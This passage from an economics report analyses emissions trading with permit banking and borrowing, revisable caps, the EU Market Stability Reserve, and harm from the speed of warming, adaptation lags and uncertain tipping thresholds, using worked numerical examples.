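Each restriction halves the gain and the loss. The ranking stays the same, but with both restrictions banking is close to fixed quantities.

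This example understates what firms can do in a programme that lasts for decades and tightens its cap. *Prices versus Quantities versus Bankable Quantities* (Fell, MacKenzie and Pizer 2012) models American climate policy, with parameters taken mostly from official estimates for the Waxman-Markey bill. The cap starts at 6 billion tonnes a year and falls by 3.4% a year. Firms learn of each cost shock only when it arrives, and they may not borrow permits. The model has no simple solution, so Fell and colleagues worked out firms' best choices backwards from the last year, then simulated 10,000 random series of cost shocks up to 2050.

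With banking, emissions and prices in the model behaved much as they would under a tax for about two decades. Compared with fixed yearly quantities, banking gained about a billion dollars a year over those decades, more than 80% of the gain from a tax. After that it added almost nothing more. Permit prices varied little at first but more each year, and by 2035 they varied as much as without banking.

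The reason is the bank that firms build up because they expect a tighter cap, as they did in the Acid Rain Program. While the bank is large, firms can use more of it when costs are high and add to it when costs are low, without needing to borrow. Suppose that costs rise for one year only, that the bank will run out *s* years later, and that there is no discounting. The permit price then rises by

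shock/(1 + s)

A shock of 10 raises the price by 1 with nine years to go and by the full 10 in the final year, as it would under fixed quantities.

The result changes when the cap does not tighten. When Fell and colleagues spread the same total of permits evenly, at 2.84 billion tonnes a year, firms wanted to borrow from the start and had no bank to use when costs rose. They could still have banked in a good year, but they rarely did, because the price was expected to rise by only about 1% a year and they could earn 5% elsewhere. A favourable shock would have to push the price down by about 20% to make banking worthwhile. In the model, 80% of a shock remains after a year, so the price would then be expected to recover by 4 points, which added to the 1% would match the 5%. A typical shock was only half as large. Small precautionary banks would not have changed the result much.

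Letting firms borrow up to four years' worth of permits brought the gains from banking almost up to those of a tax. A higher discount rate of 7% widened the gap, because firms saved fewer permits and the bank ran out sooner.

### Shocks that last

If costs are high only this year, firms with banked permits can use more of them now and make up the cuts later. If costs will stay high, they gain nothing by waiting. In the small economy, costs stay high when both shocks are +10. Firms then cut 50 units in each decade, the price is 60, and banking makes no difference.

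Many real shocks fall between temporary and permanent. If 80% of a shock remains after each year, about a tenth remains after ten years. With nine years until the bank runs out and no discounting, a shock of 10 that fades at this rate raises the permit price by about 4.5, compared with 1 for a shock of the same size that passes within the year. When Fell and colleagues assumed that shocks pass within the year, they found that banking gained nearly as much as a tax.

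Richard Newell and William Pizer suggested in 2003 that full banking and borrowing would make permits behave much like a tax unless shocks were permanent, as Newell, Pizer and Zhang report. Newell and Pizer also estimated the advantage of a price over fixed quantities for global climate policy, which Fell and colleagues quote as about half a billion dollars for a one-year policy and 35 billion for a forty-year one.

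Parsons and Taschini (2011), in *Stocks & Shocks*, argue that lasting shocks also undermine the usual case for a carbon tax. In their model, firms have to meet a fixed total of emissions at the lowest cost. If every shock passes immediately, the cheapest plan is to let emissions vary while the price stays almost steady, which a tax achieves approximately. If every shock is permanent, the cheapest plan is to keep to the planned emissions and let the price vary, which fixed yearly quantities achieve exactly.

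Under a tax, a permanent shock changes emissions in the same direction every year, and the changes add up. This weakens the usual argument for a tax, which is that one year's emissions hardly change the stock, so marginal harm is nearly flat. Suppose a tax stays fixed for ten years and harm depends only on the final total. Let *c* be the slope of marginal cost in one year and *b* the slope of marginal harm in the total. If each year brings a new, independent shock, the tax beats fixed quantities when *b* is less than *c*. If one shock lasts for all ten years, *b* has to be less than a tenth of *c*. Parsons and Taschini conclude that the choice depends on the slopes measured over the whole period, and that accumulation alone does not settle it.

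For carbon dioxide, *b* might still be small enough for a tax to be the better choice. But lasting shocks can also change the harm from emissions. A new technology that makes cuts cheaper for decades will reduce emissions for decades, so the future stock will be smaller and a tonne emitted today may do less harm. The shadow cost of the stock then falls together with the cost of cuts. Berreby, Wang and Wang (2021), in *Prices versus Quantities Revisited*, find that such joint shifts matter as much to the ranking as the two slopes.

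Suppose one decade's emissions hardly affect marginal harm, so that *b* is zero. When costs are 10 higher and harm is unchanged, the government would want firms to cut 10 units less. A tax of 50 makes them do that, and society gains 50 compared with a fixed quantity. If the same shock also raises the harm from a tonne by 5, the government would want firms to cut only 5 units less. The tax still makes them cut 10 less, so it does no better than the fixed quantity. If harm rises by more than 5, the fixed quantity is better, even though marginal harm is flat.

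Karp and Traeger make a related objection in *Taxes Versus Quantities Reassessed* (2024). They accept that the curve for the harm from current emissions is nearly flat, but they argue that Weitzman's comparison of slopes fails for climate change when the uncertainty comes from shocks to technology, and they derive a different test for greenhouse gases. This leaves the case for a carbon tax weaker than the older literature suggested, though how much weaker depends on how long cost shocks last and how strongly they affect future emissions.

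Governments could let firms shift taxes, as well as permits, over time. Heutel's *Bankable Prices* (2018) models a tax that a firm may pay at either this period's rate or the next period's. If the government announces both rates in advance and keeps to them, firms pay the lower rate on everything they emit, so the result is the same as under a single tax rate. Weitzman's ranking of the other three policies then still holds.

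Heutel finds an additional gain from letting firms shift permits or tax payments between periods if the government observes the first period's costs and then changes the second period's policy. Banking can then do better than fixed quantities even for a flow pollutant whose marginal harm is steeper than marginal cost. In the small economy with *b* = 1.5 and equally large fresh shocks in both decades, Heutel's formula gives banking a loss of 15 if none of the first shock carries over and a gain of about 2 if half of it does.

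## Caps that will be revised

Most earlier results, except Heutel's, assume that the government fixes every cap at the start and that firms believe the caps will not change. In practice, governments revise caps when costs, estimates of harm or parliamentary majorities change, and firms that can bank or borrow permits react as soon as they expect a revision.

### Steering today's price with the next cap

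*Prices versus Quantities with Policy Updating* (Pizer and Prest, 2016) models a government that sets the first period's permits before it knows what cuts will cost or how much harm emissions will do, and cannot change them when it learns more. It then sets the second period's permits by a rule it has already announced. Firms know the costs, the harm and the rule before they decide how much to emit. In the simplest version, there is no discounting and the same shock affects both periods.

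Suppose the pollutant in the small economy is smog, the government has issued 50 permits for the first decade, and each cut turns out to cost 10 more than expected in both decades. Firms should now emit 55 units in each decade, because the next cut would then cost 55 and prevent 55 of harm. The government cannot issue five more permits in time for the first decade, but firms expect it to issue 60 for the second, with 55 for that decade and 5 to make up for the first. They therefore expect 110 permits in all and face the same costs in both decades, so they borrow 5 and emit 55 units in each. The price is 55 from the start instead of 60, although the government has not yet issued the extra permits that lower it.

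The table compares this with other policies. The loss is the extra cost and harm relative to the first-best.

| Policy | Emissions | Price | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 permits per decade, never revised | 50, 50 | 60, 60 | 50 |
| No trading between decades, second issue revised | 50, 55 | 60, 55 | 25 |
| Tax of 50, revised for the second decade | 60, 55 | 50, 55 | 25 |
| Banking and borrowing, second issue revised | 55, 55 | 55, 55 | 0 |

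A revised tax does worse than a revised cap because firms pay the current tax rate regardless of what they expect the later rate to be. A permit that firms can use in either decade has to have the same price in both, so the price they expect in the second decade sets the price in the first.

The first issue doesn't have to be right, as long as firms expect the government to correct the total. If the government issues 70 permits and then 40, firms bank 15 and again emit 55 units in each decade. The method can therefore work without borrowing if the first issue is large enough. With discounting, the government also needs a repayment ratio. If firms discount at 50% per decade, the ratio for smog is 1.5, as in Kling and Rubin's remedy. Firms that borrow 5 permits then owe 7.5, so the second issue has to be 62.5.

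The permit price responds to news about harm in the same way. Suppose costs are as expected, but scientists find that each unit does 10 more harm. Firms should then emit 45 units in each decade, so the government issues 40 permits in the second. Firms foresee this and bank 5 permits straight away, so the price rises to 55 ten years before the cap changes.

Weitzman's model gives a different result for banking because its government sets both caps before any shock and never revises them. Banking in his model only spreads a fixed total over time, whereas in Pizer and Prest's model it also lets an expected change in the total take effect early. Pizer and Prest agree that Weitzman's result holds if firms don't expect the government to act on new information.

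### Politics in the updates

The mechanism passes on bad revisions as quickly as good ones. Suppose costs and harm are as expected, but firms foresee that a new government will act as if each unit did 20 less harm than it does. That government will want emissions of 60 units in the second decade and will issue enough permits to cover both those emissions and what firms have borrowed. The price falls to 40 at once, and firms emit 60 units in both decades. Under a tax, the first decade's rate stays at 50 and only the second decade's is wrong.

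Pizer and Prest call such distortions "noise" and derive a test. A tax beats bankable permits if

variance of noise > variance of harm news + (b/c)² × variance of cost news

Here *b* and *c* are again the slopes of marginal harm and marginal cost. For smog the slopes are equal, so if typical shocks to cost and harm are both 10, the tax does better once the typical political distortion exceeds about 14.

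Pizer and Prest's main case is the American sulphur dioxide market. From 2004 the government planned a tighter rule for 2010, based on evidence that the gas harmed health more than people had thought. The permit price moved with expectations of the rule years before it could take effect. From 2006 the price fell as the Environmental Protection Agency reconsidered the rule and courts struck it down, and the price reached zero well before 2010. A tax would have missed the early improvement but would have kept its existing rate when the permit price collapsed. They leave open which policy would have done better overall.

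For climate policy, they estimate that bankable permits beat a tax by about $2 billion over five years if governments revise policy every five years. They assume that a few years' emissions hardly change marginal harm. A tax equal to the harm is then right whatever it costs to cut emissions, so only news about harm affects the comparison. They measure that news from one revision, in which the US government raised its estimate of the harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide from $24 to $37 in three years. On that basis, a tax set one year ahead would lose about $175 million a year. The error grows as estimates drift, so the loss reaches $2.4 billion if governments wait five years to revise the tax and $25.5 billion if they wait twenty.

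One revision is weak evidence of how much such estimates vary, and the $2 billion figure leaves out political noise. When marginal harm is flat, a tax does better if political swings in policy are larger than honest revisions of the harm estimate, and Pizer and Prest think this is plausible. The $2 billion advantage could therefore become a loss. In the journal version, Pizer and Prest (2020) also find that the case for a tax is stronger if firms predict revisions badly.

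### A regulator who sees a full bank

A government that can influence today's price by promising a future cap may not want to keep the promise. Economists call such a plan time-inconsistent. Suppose the pollutant is smog, there is no discounting, and cuts in the small economy cost 10 less than expected in the first decade only. The best emissions are 45 units in the first decade and 50 in the second, at prices of 45 and 50. Banking makes the two prices equal, so the government has to compromise. If it promises to issue 45 permits in the second decade, firms bank 7.5 of their first 50 and emit 42.5 units and then 52.5, each 2.5 away from the best level.

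By the second decade, the government can no longer change first-decade emissions. It now wants second-decade emissions of 50 units, and because firms have banked 7.5 permits, it would rather issue 42.5 than the 45 it promised. Firms that foresee this expect a price of 50, so they bank 10 permits and emit only 40 units in the first decade. The loss relative to the first-best doubles from 12.5 to 25.

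In a competitive market, firms bank more permits if they expect the government to respond to their saving by issuing fewer, because no single firm's saving affects the next issue and a smaller issue makes saved permits more valuable. Firms would bank less if the government cancelled or devalued the permits they already held, or if a few large firms knew that their own saving would reduce the cap.

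Kuusela and Lintunen (2019), in *A Cap-and-Trade Commitment Policy with Allowance Banking*, analyse this problem for a flow pollutant in a programme with no end date, where firms may bank but not borrow and costs change independently in each period. The regulator fixes the total number of permits available in a period, including banked ones, so each permit that firms bank reduces the next issue by one. In bad periods firms use every permit. In good periods they bank some, which keeps the price from falling below the discounted price they expect for the next period.

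A regulator that can commit in advance takes into account that issuing more permits next period lowers the price floor now. One that cannot commit takes firms' expectations as given and chooses the supply that suits periods in which firms use every permit. With commitment, banking is never worse than both a tax and permits without banking, but without commitment it can be the worst of the three when marginal harm rises steeply and the discount rate is low.

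When marginal cost and marginal harm have similar slopes, banking without borrowing can also do better than both a single price and a fixed quantity, a result that never occurs in Weitzman's model. It creates a price floor when costs are low and leaves the quantity fixed when they are high, so the permit supply follows the marginal harm curve more closely than a single price or quantity can.

Commitment to future caps is worth more when periods are short, because a smaller fall in costs is enough to make firms bank permits. If firms expect a price of 50 next decade and discount at 50% per decade, banking keeps today's price from falling below about 33, so costs have to fall by 17 before anyone banks. With yearly caps and a discount rate of 4% per year, the minimum price is about 48, and a fall of 2 is enough.

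### Permit debt

Firms that have borrowed permits benefit if the next cap is loose, while firms that have banked them benefit if it is tight. In the small economy with discounting, firms that have borrowed 10 permits owe 600 at the second-decade price of 60. If the government then issues 10 extra permits, the price falls to 50 and the debt to 500, while firms that had banked 10 permits lose 100. Firms that have borrowed also benefit if the government ends the scheme, because their debt disappears.

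This weakens the cap only if the government is willing to give way. With a flow pollutant such as smog, the borrowed units did their harm in the first decade, and repayment cannot undo it. Repayment would hold second-decade emissions to 40 units, where the last unit cut costs 60 and prevents only 40 of harm. A government that cares only about the public will therefore issue 10 more permits and let firms emit 50 units. With a stock pollutant, where only the final total does harm, the borrowed units still count toward that total, and the last unit cut costs 60 and prevents 60 of harm. The government then has its own reason to insist on repayment, so permit debt is more credible for a stock pollutant than for a flow pollutant.

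Firms also have to foresee the concession. If they expect the government to keep the price of smog permits at 50 in the second decade, they borrow until the first-decade price falls to 50/1.5, or 33. They then borrow 17 permits instead of 10, which makes the concession harder for the government to refuse, and emit 67 units in the first decade and 50 in the second. Cost and harm together come to 4,444, compared with 4,333 if the government enforced repayment and 4,167 without borrowing.

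Even if the government keeps to its cap, individual borrowers may go out of business before repaying. Suppose one in ten will, and every firm knows it may be that one. A borrowed permit then costs a firm less on average, so firms borrow 13 permits instead of 10 and never repay 1.3 of them. Total emissions exceed the cap by that amount unless someone else is liable. Australia's check on a borrower's future emissions and South Korea's falling limits on borrowing reduce this risk, as would the bank liability that Bednar and colleagues propose.

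Governments can default too. Canada's emissions were far above its limit under the Kyoto Protocol, and in December 2011 it announced that it would leave, so it never had to make up the excess. Avoiding this debt was not its only motive, but the protocol's 30% penalty on the excess gave it one more reason to leave.

A cap can also fail when firms have no permit debt. Pizer and Prest point out that New Jersey left the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative in 2011, and that programme officially bars borrowing. Banked permits do not guarantee a tight cap either. Owners of sulphur dioxide permits had good reason to defend the stricter rule, but the permit price still fell to zero. The argument from debt is a reason to limit how much firms borrow and for how long, but it does not show that a cap without borrowing is safe.

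### Caps that respond to the bank

A government can reduce its own discretion by announcing a formula that ties the next issue of permits to the size of the bank. The bank is informative, because firms save more when cuts are cheap. Under ordinary banking, a government that sees firms saving learns that the total is too generous but has promised not to change it. Gerlagh and Heijmans (2021), in *Regulating Stock Externalities*, work out the best formula when only the final total does harm. If firms emit one unit less than planned in the first of two periods, the total number of permits should change by

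(1 + α)c / ((1 − α)b + c)

units in the same direction. Here α (alpha) is the share of a cost shock that carries over to the second period, and *b* is the slope of marginal harm in the total.

Suppose that in the small economy *b* is 0.5, half of each shock carries over, and there is no discounting. The response is then 1.2, meaning that each banked permit reduces the next issue by 1.2 permits. Suppose also that cuts cost 10 less than expected in the first decade. If the total stays fixed at 100, firms bank 2.5 permits and the price is 42.5. If firms know that banking will reduce the next issue, they bank 6.25 permits, the second issue falls from 50 to 42.5, and the price is 46.25. That price equals marginal harm at the resulting total emissions of 92.5 units. The response would be 0.67 if none of the shock carried over and 2 if all of it did.

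Gerlagh and Heijmans change only the number of new permits issued and leave banked ones at full value, because in their model a unit does the same harm whenever firms emit it. Their formula also assumes firms bank permits because cuts are cheap now. Firms may instead bank them because they expect scarcity later, and a rule based only on the size of the bank would treat both cases the same.

### The EU's Market Stability Reserve

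The largest working example of such a rule is the Market Stability Reserve, which the EU has operated since 2019. By 2013 firms had more than two billion surplus permits, about as many as one year's cap, and the price had fallen as low as €5. Each year the European Commission now counts the permits in circulation, those that firms hold but have not used, and adjusts the number that governments will auction over the twelve months from September.

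| Permits in circulation | Change in auctions |
|---|---|
| Above 1,096 million | Withdraw 24% of the permits in circulation |
| 833 to 1,096 million | Withdraw the excess over 833 million |
| 400 to 833 million | None |
| Below 400 million | Add 100 million from the reserve |

Withdrawn permits go into the reserve, so withdrawal by itself only delays their use. Since 2023 the EU has also cancelled permits in the reserve above a threshold, which lowers total emissions. According to *Shooting blanks* (2026), a briefing by the campaign group Carbon Market Watch, the EU cancelled 2.5 billion permits at the start of 2023 and about 3.4 billion in all by early 2026.

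The European Commission's *Publication of the total number of allowances in circulation in 2025* (2026) reports that firms held 1,023 million permits at the end of 2025, down from 1,148 million a year earlier. The reserve will therefore take in 190 million permits from September 2026 to August 2027, compared with 276 million in the previous twelve months. Because the surplus is now in the middle band, each additional banked permit reduces the next year's auctions by one permit, rather than by about a quarter of a permit as it does when the surplus is above 1,096 million.

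Cancellation makes total emissions depend on how many permits firms bank. Gerlagh, Heijmans and Knut Einar Rosendahl argued in 2021 that, as a result, a policy announced now to reduce demand for permits far in the future can raise total emissions. Firms expect permits to be worth less later, so they bank fewer, and the reserve cancels fewer.

Suppose the government in the small economy issues 70 permits in the first decade and 30 in the second, firms discount at 50% per decade, and the government cancels half a permit from the second issue for each permit banked. Firms bank 12.5 permits, and total emissions are 93.75 units. If the government announces that it will close power stations in the second decade, lowering that decade's unregulated emissions by 10 units, firms bank only 7.5 permits and the total rises to 96.25. If the closure instead lowers the first decade's unregulated emissions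 by 10 units, firms bank 20 permits and the total falls to 90. Under a fixed cap, neither closure would change the total.

The EU has moved to weaken cancellation. On 1 April 2026 the Commission proposed ending it so that the reserve could keep more permits for years when supply is short. Carbon Market Watch replied that the market would have a surplus until at least 2031, and quoted an estimate that ending cancellation could add up to 900 million tonnes of emissions. On 20 October governments and the European Parliament agreed to keep cancellation but raise the threshold from 400 million to 700 million permits, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens carbon market rules but keeps controversial invalidation tool*. Adnkronos' *Ets, l'Europarlamento cambia le regole del mercato della CO₂* reports that Parliament approved the deal on 24 November by 403 votes to 78, with 146 abstentions.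 Governments still had to adopt it formally.

The reserve held 400 million permits at the start of 2026, and the Commission's schedule brings it to about 647 million by the start of 2027. The EU would then cancel 247 million permits under the old threshold of 400 million, but none under the new threshold of 700 million, if it is in force by then. Until the reserve reaches 700 million, a policy that changes how much firms bank will mostly change when emissions occur, so both the benefit and the perverse effect of cancellation become smaller.

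The reserve's thresholds are fixed numbers, while the cap shrinks. Carbon Market Watch calculates that 833 million permits equalled 60% of the cap in 2024 but will equal 112% in 2031. The 100 million permits that the reserve releases when supply is short would be a quarter of the cap in 2035. A wider reform that the Commission proposed in July 2026 would recalibrate these settings, according to Mondaq's *Reforming The Market Stability Reserve* (2026). The law of 2018 set the cancellation threshold at the previous year's auction volume, a reform in 2023 changed it to 400 million, and the 2026 deal raises it to 700 million. To estimate the number of permits in 2035, firms therefore have to predict changes in the rules as well as the size of the bank.

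## Harm from speed, slow adaptation and unknown thresholds

A government's rule for banking and borrowing has to suit the way the pollutant does harm, whether the government fixes its caps or revises them every few years. Some harms are neither plain flow harm nor plain stock harm, because a stock may do damage by growing quickly, by growing faster than people can adjust to it, or by passing a point beyond which something breaks.

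### Harm from the speed of change

If nothing decays, the stock grows each year by the amount firms emit. Harm from the speed of growth then depends on the current rate of emission, so the results for smog also apply, including the interest on borrowed permits. Carbon dioxide comes close to this case. Warming follows cumulative emissions with a delay of only about ten years, so the speed of warming roughly follows yearly emissions.

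*Optimal climate policy when warming rate matters* (Taconet, 2020) gives several reasons why the speed of warming does damage of its own. Plants and animals need time to migrate or evolve, engineers have to design buildings for a wider range of conditions, and owners scrap equipment early. Some of this damage ends once the climate settles and people have bought air conditioners or switched crops. *DICE-RD* (Michaelis and Wirths, 2019) collects estimates of the fastest warming that most species can cope with, which range from 0.05°C to 0.2°C per decade. According to one study it cites, only 30% of affected ecosystems and 17% of affected forests could adapt within a century at 0.3°C per decade.

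Most economic models of climate change leave out the speed of warming. An early exception, *Optimal carbon emissions trajectories when damages depend on the rate or level* (Peck and Teisberg, 1994), compared a model in which damage depends on the amount of warming with one in which it depends on the speed. Michaelis and Wirths report that this choice affected the best emission cuts less than the shape of the damage curve did. The shape matters because if damage rises with the square of the speed, warming twice as fast does four times the damage, and if it rises with the cube, eight times.

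Peck and Teisberg never combined the two kinds of damage. Taconet does, by adding damage from the speed of warming to Dietz and Venmans's model. The best long-run level of warming stays the same, and so does the total carbon dioxide emitted on the way there. But emissions start 16% to 52% lower than they would if only the level of warming did damage, then fall less steeply, and the two paths do not cross for at least 150 years. In the central case, the carbon price starts 39% higher.

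The total stays the same because Taconet assumes that damage rises with the square of the speed. As emissions approach zero, so does the extra speed damage from one more tonne, and speed no longer affects the decision about where to stop. If damage were proportional to speed, the last tonne would still cause some speed damage, and the best long-run warming would be lower. In another version of the paper, Taconet holds the total loss from climate change constant and still finds that the starting price is higher when more of the loss comes from speed, so the price does not rise simply because a second kind of damage was added to the first.

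In the small economy, speed harm raises the repayment ratio for borrowed permits. When only the final total of 100 units does harm, the best split is 60 and 40 and the repayment ratio is 1. If emitting *e* units in a decade also causes speed harm of *e*²/4, the best split of the same 100 units is 53 and 47 and the ratio is 1.31. If the speed harm is *e*²/2, the best split is 50 and 50 and the ratio is 1.5, the same as for smog.

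For carbon dioxide, a rough calculation from Taconet's central case suggests that harm from the speed of warming also raises the interest rate permits should earn. About 28% of the starting price reflects this harm. If that part should earn the full discount rate of about 4% a year and the rest 0.8%, the rate based on Dietz and Venmans's values, permits should earn about 1.7%. A firm that borrowed a permit for ten years would then repay 1.18 permits, compared with 1.08 at the 0.8% rate.

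The 28% is little more than a guess, since no one has measured what fast warming costs a whole economy. Taconet follows Peck and Teisberg in assuming that a plausible speed causes a plausible loss, and the central value implies a loss of about 1.5% of output at 0.2°C per decade. Michaelis and Wirths (2020), in the published version of *DICE-RD*, assume that speed does no harm below 0.1°C per decade and that at 0.2°C it raises the damage from the level of warming by 2.5%. If that damage were 2% of output, speed would add 0.05% of output, a thirtieth of Taconet's figure. Michaelis and Wirths describe the empirical basis of their approach as poor.

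The two assumptions also lead to different timing for the extra cuts. Taconet's speed damage is a share of output however warm the world is, so it justifies extra cuts at once. In Michaelis and Wirths's model, speed damage multiplies the damage from the level of warming, which is small at first. The extra cuts therefore grow slowly and peak at almost six percentage points of emissions around 2070. They slow warming in 2060 only from 0.325°C to 0.314°C per decade, probably in part because the model is a variant of DICE, which has a slow climate response.

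If speed does harm only above a limit, a single repayment ratio is a poor fit. Repayment should cover only the stock harm when borrowing keeps growth below the limit, and should be much higher when borrowing pushes growth above it. A cap on the number of permits a firm may borrow suits such a limit better than a surcharge. But species and industries have different limits, as two reviewers told Michaelis and Wirths, so the total harm across them rises gradually with speed.

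A stock that decays is a harder case because it does not grow at the rate of emission. If firms emit a steady 10 units a year of a gas that decays at 8% a year, roughly as methane does, the stock eventually levels off at 125 units, and the harm from speed ends although emissions have not changed. An extra unit makes the stock grow faster in the year it is emitted and more slowly in later years, as the unit decays. If harm were proportional to speed and slower growth counted as a benefit, the later benefit, discounted at 4%, would offset two thirds of the initial harm. Taconet suggests that speed damage strengthens the case for cutting short-lived gases soon. That is true of cuts made now, which slow warming quickly, but once the stock has levelled off, a cap on a steady flow of methane does not reduce speed any further.

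### Outrunning adaptation

Speed does harm largely because adjustment takes time, which suggests measuring how far adjustment lags behind. The adaptation gap *G* is the distance between the stock and the level to which society has adjusted. Suppose the stock does not decay and grows by *E* units a year, while society closes a share δ (delta) of the gap each year. Then

dG/dt = E − δG

This is the standard stock equation, with the gap in place of the stock and the speed of adaptation in place of the decay rate. The application is this report's own, and the numbers are invented.

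If the stock grows by 10 units a year, the gap settles at 10/δ. With slow adaptation (δ = 0.2), that is 50 units. With fast adaptation (δ = 2), which would close the gap in half a year if it kept its initial pace, it is 5 units. If two years' growth then happens in one, the gap rises by the end of that year from 50 to 59 units (18%) with slow adaptation and from 5 to 9.3 units (86%) with fast adaptation. The proportional increase is smaller with slow adaptation because the gap still includes growth from many earlier years. With fast adaptation, the gap consists almost entirely of recent growth, so it nearly doubles when growth doubles.

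Suppose also that harm rises with the square of the gap, and that no growth follows in the second year. The burst then adds about 1% to two ordinary years' harm if adaptation is slow and 38% if it is fast, compared with 100% for a pure flow pollutant. The harm is therefore more like that of a flow when adaptation is fast, and more like that of a stock when it is slow. Slow adaptation is still more harmful overall, because the gap before the burst is ten times as wide, which makes the yearly harm a hundred times as large.

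Because the equation is the same, Leiby and Rubin's rule gives the permit interest rate, with δ in place of the decay rate. For a permit borrowed for one year at a discount rate of 4%, the repayment ratio is

R = e^(−δ) + (1.04 − e^(−δ)) × h₁/h₂

Here h₁ is the harm that an extra unit of gap does this year, and h₂ is the yearly harm it does from next year on. The term e^(−δ) is the share of a unit of gap still open after a year, which is 82% with slow adaptation and 14% with fast. The table also gives the two limiting cases.

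| Harm from a unit of gap this year, compared with later years | No adaptation | δ = 0.2 | δ = 2 | Immediate adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half as much | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| The same | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| Twice as much | 1.08 | 1.26 | 1.94 | 2.08 |

The speed of adaptation makes no difference when the gap does the same harm every year, for the same reason that decay made none, but it matters when some years are worse than others. If harm rises with the gap, borrowing is worse in a year when the gap is already unusually wide. With fast adaptation, a borrower in such a year might have to repay nearly two permits for each one borrowed, while with slow adaptation a modest surcharge would be enough.

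The model assumes that society closes a fixed share of the gap, so it adjusts faster when it is further behind. But many adjustments have a maximum pace, however large the gap. For example, Taconet cites a study which found that plants on 30% of the Earth's land could not migrate fast enough to keep up with projected warming.

If society can adjust to at most 12 units of growth a year, growth of 10 a year leaves no gap. Packing two years' growth into the first year opens a gap of 8 units, which takes eight months to close. If growth runs at 15 a year, the gap widens by 3 units every year. Each extra unit then keeps the gap one unit larger until the gap closes, so the gap behaves like a stock that does not decay. The same pollutant can therefore call for a strict rule on when permits are used while growth is just below society's capacity, and a looser one once growth has long exceeded it,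 though the total then matters more than the timing.

### A threshold nobody can see

Some stocks do little harm until they pass a threshold, such as the temperature at which an ice sheet begins an irreversible retreat. If everyone knows where the threshold is, it works as a ceiling, and firms may choose freely when to use their permits as long as the stock stays below it. If the stock does not decay, firms should be able to borrow permits one for one, as with the reservoir.

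The position of the threshold is usually uncertain. Lemoine and Traeger (2012), in *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change*, assume that it is equally likely to lie anywhere between the highest temperature so far and 4.27°C above the 1900 level. The chance of crossing it in a given year is then that year's rise in temperature divided by the distance left to 4.27°C. If the temperature does not rise, the chance is zero, because the world has already been at those temperatures without crossing the threshold.

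From the starting point in their model, about 0.7°C in 2005, one further degree of warming would carry a 28% risk of crossing the threshold. If that degree did not cross it, the next would carry a 39% risk, because the threshold would then have to lie in a narrower range. The combined risk is 56%, the same as for two degrees in a single step. Each new increment carries its risk only once, and the total does not depend on when the warming happens.

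Discounting still makes early risk worse than late risk. Suppose the threshold in the small economy is equally likely to lie at any of the next 400 units, and crossing it does harm of 20,000. Seen from the start, each unit has a 1 in 400 chance of being the one that crosses, so its expected harm is 50 whenever firms emit it. If the government keeps the same caps after the crossing, perhaps because nobody can tell it has happened, the repayment ratio is 1.5. Firms that borrow 10 permits one for one save 83 and raise discounted expected harm by 167. The increase for smog was 250 because crowding smog emissions into one decade does extra harm, which it doesn't do when the harm comes from an unknown threshold.

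If people learn at once that they have crossed the threshold, the ratio should be lower. After 60 safe units, each remaining unit has a 1 in 340 chance of crossing it, so the efficient price rises between the decades and replaces part of the interest. Lemoine and Traeger's numerical results show a rising effect of this kind. In their model, the best carbon tax in 2015 goes up from about $10 a tonne to $13.50 if crossing the threshold would double the climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide, and to $14 if it would weaken the absorption of the gas by oceans and land by three quarters. The published version, *Watch Your Step* (2014), reports that the possibility of tipping raises the tax more strongly over time and lowers peak warming by up to 0.5°C. *Ambiguous tipping points* (2016) finds that dislike of uncertainty about the probabilities themselves raises the tax only slightly.

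Other economists model catastrophe as a risk that recurs every year and grows with the stock. Holding the stock constant is then never safe, and the longer it stays high, the greater the danger. The table shows the chance of a catastrophe by the end of the second decade under four assumptions. In the third column, each unit emitted adds a risk proportional to emissions in its decade, which is 1 in 400 when that decade's emissions are 50 units. In the last column, each unit of stock adds 0.2 percentage points of risk in every decade.

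| Emissions, first and second decade | Known ceiling of 100 | Unknown threshold | Unknown threshold, speed adds risk | Recurring risk from the stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 50 | 0% | 25% | 25% | 28% |
| 60, 40 | 0% | 25% | 26% | 30% |
| 100, 0 | 0% | 25% | 50% | 36% |
| 120, then remove 20 | 100% | 30% | 72% | 39% |

The last row is a hard case for schemes that let emitters overshoot a carbon budget and remove the excess later, as Bednar and colleagues propose. When the threshold is unknown, removing 20 units later does not undo the risk to the public that firms created by emitting them. Interest on the carbon debt can make firms pay for that risk but cannot reverse it.

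Default does more harm under a known ceiling than under an unknown threshold. If one borrower in ten defaults and total emissions exceed the cap by 1.3 units, the excess adds about a third of a percentage point to the risk of catastrophe when the threshold is unknown. When the ceiling is known and the cap leaves no margin, the same excess causes the full catastrophe. A regulator who allows borrowing up to a ceiling therefore has to set the cap some way below it.

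An unknown threshold resembles a ceiling when its range is known. If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 80 and 120 units, the first 80 are safe, and a total of 100 carries a 50% risk. Firms that emit 60 units and then 40 run all of that risk in the second decade, as they would if they emitted 50 and then 50. Borrowing 10 permits brings none of the risk forward, so one-for-one trading is right until first-decade emissions pass 80.

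Speed may also raise the risk from each increment. Taconet cites a finding that warming of 0.3°C per decade, sustained for a century, could shut down the Atlantic Ocean circulation that carries heat northwards, while the same 3°C reached more slowly would only weaken it. Michaelis and Wirths leave tipping points out of their model because the speeds that make them much more likely are far above those that harm ecosystems. However, warming in their business-as-usual case continues at 0.33°C to 0.40°C per decade until 2120. On that path, the third column of the table may describe the Atlantic circulation better than the second.

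### Damage already under way

Lemoine and Traeger's planner knows that every temperature reached so far is safe. But an ice sheet could pass its threshold decades before anyone noticed. Liski and Salanié (2026), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, add a random delay between the stock passing the threshold and the catastrophe. They compare this to a skater on thin ice, who may hear the first crack and still have time to turn back. In their model, however, there is no such warning, and people learn that the stock has passed the threshold only when the catastrophe happens.

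The delay lowers the present value of each unit's expected harm. If the delay averages 20 years and the discount rate is 4%, the reduction is 44%. It is the same for early and late units, so the repayment ratio stays the same.

Speed also affects what people can infer from the absence of a catastrophe so far. In the small economy, with the same average delay, suppose the stock has reached 100 units without a catastrophe. If firms emitted them evenly over the past 20 years, the chance that they have already crossed the threshold is 17%. If they emitted them all in the past five years, it is 23%. If they spread them over 20 years and then stopped for another 20, it is 7%. The original risk of crossing was 25% in each case, but the chance is highest after the five-year burst because there has been less time for a crossing to cause a catastrophe.

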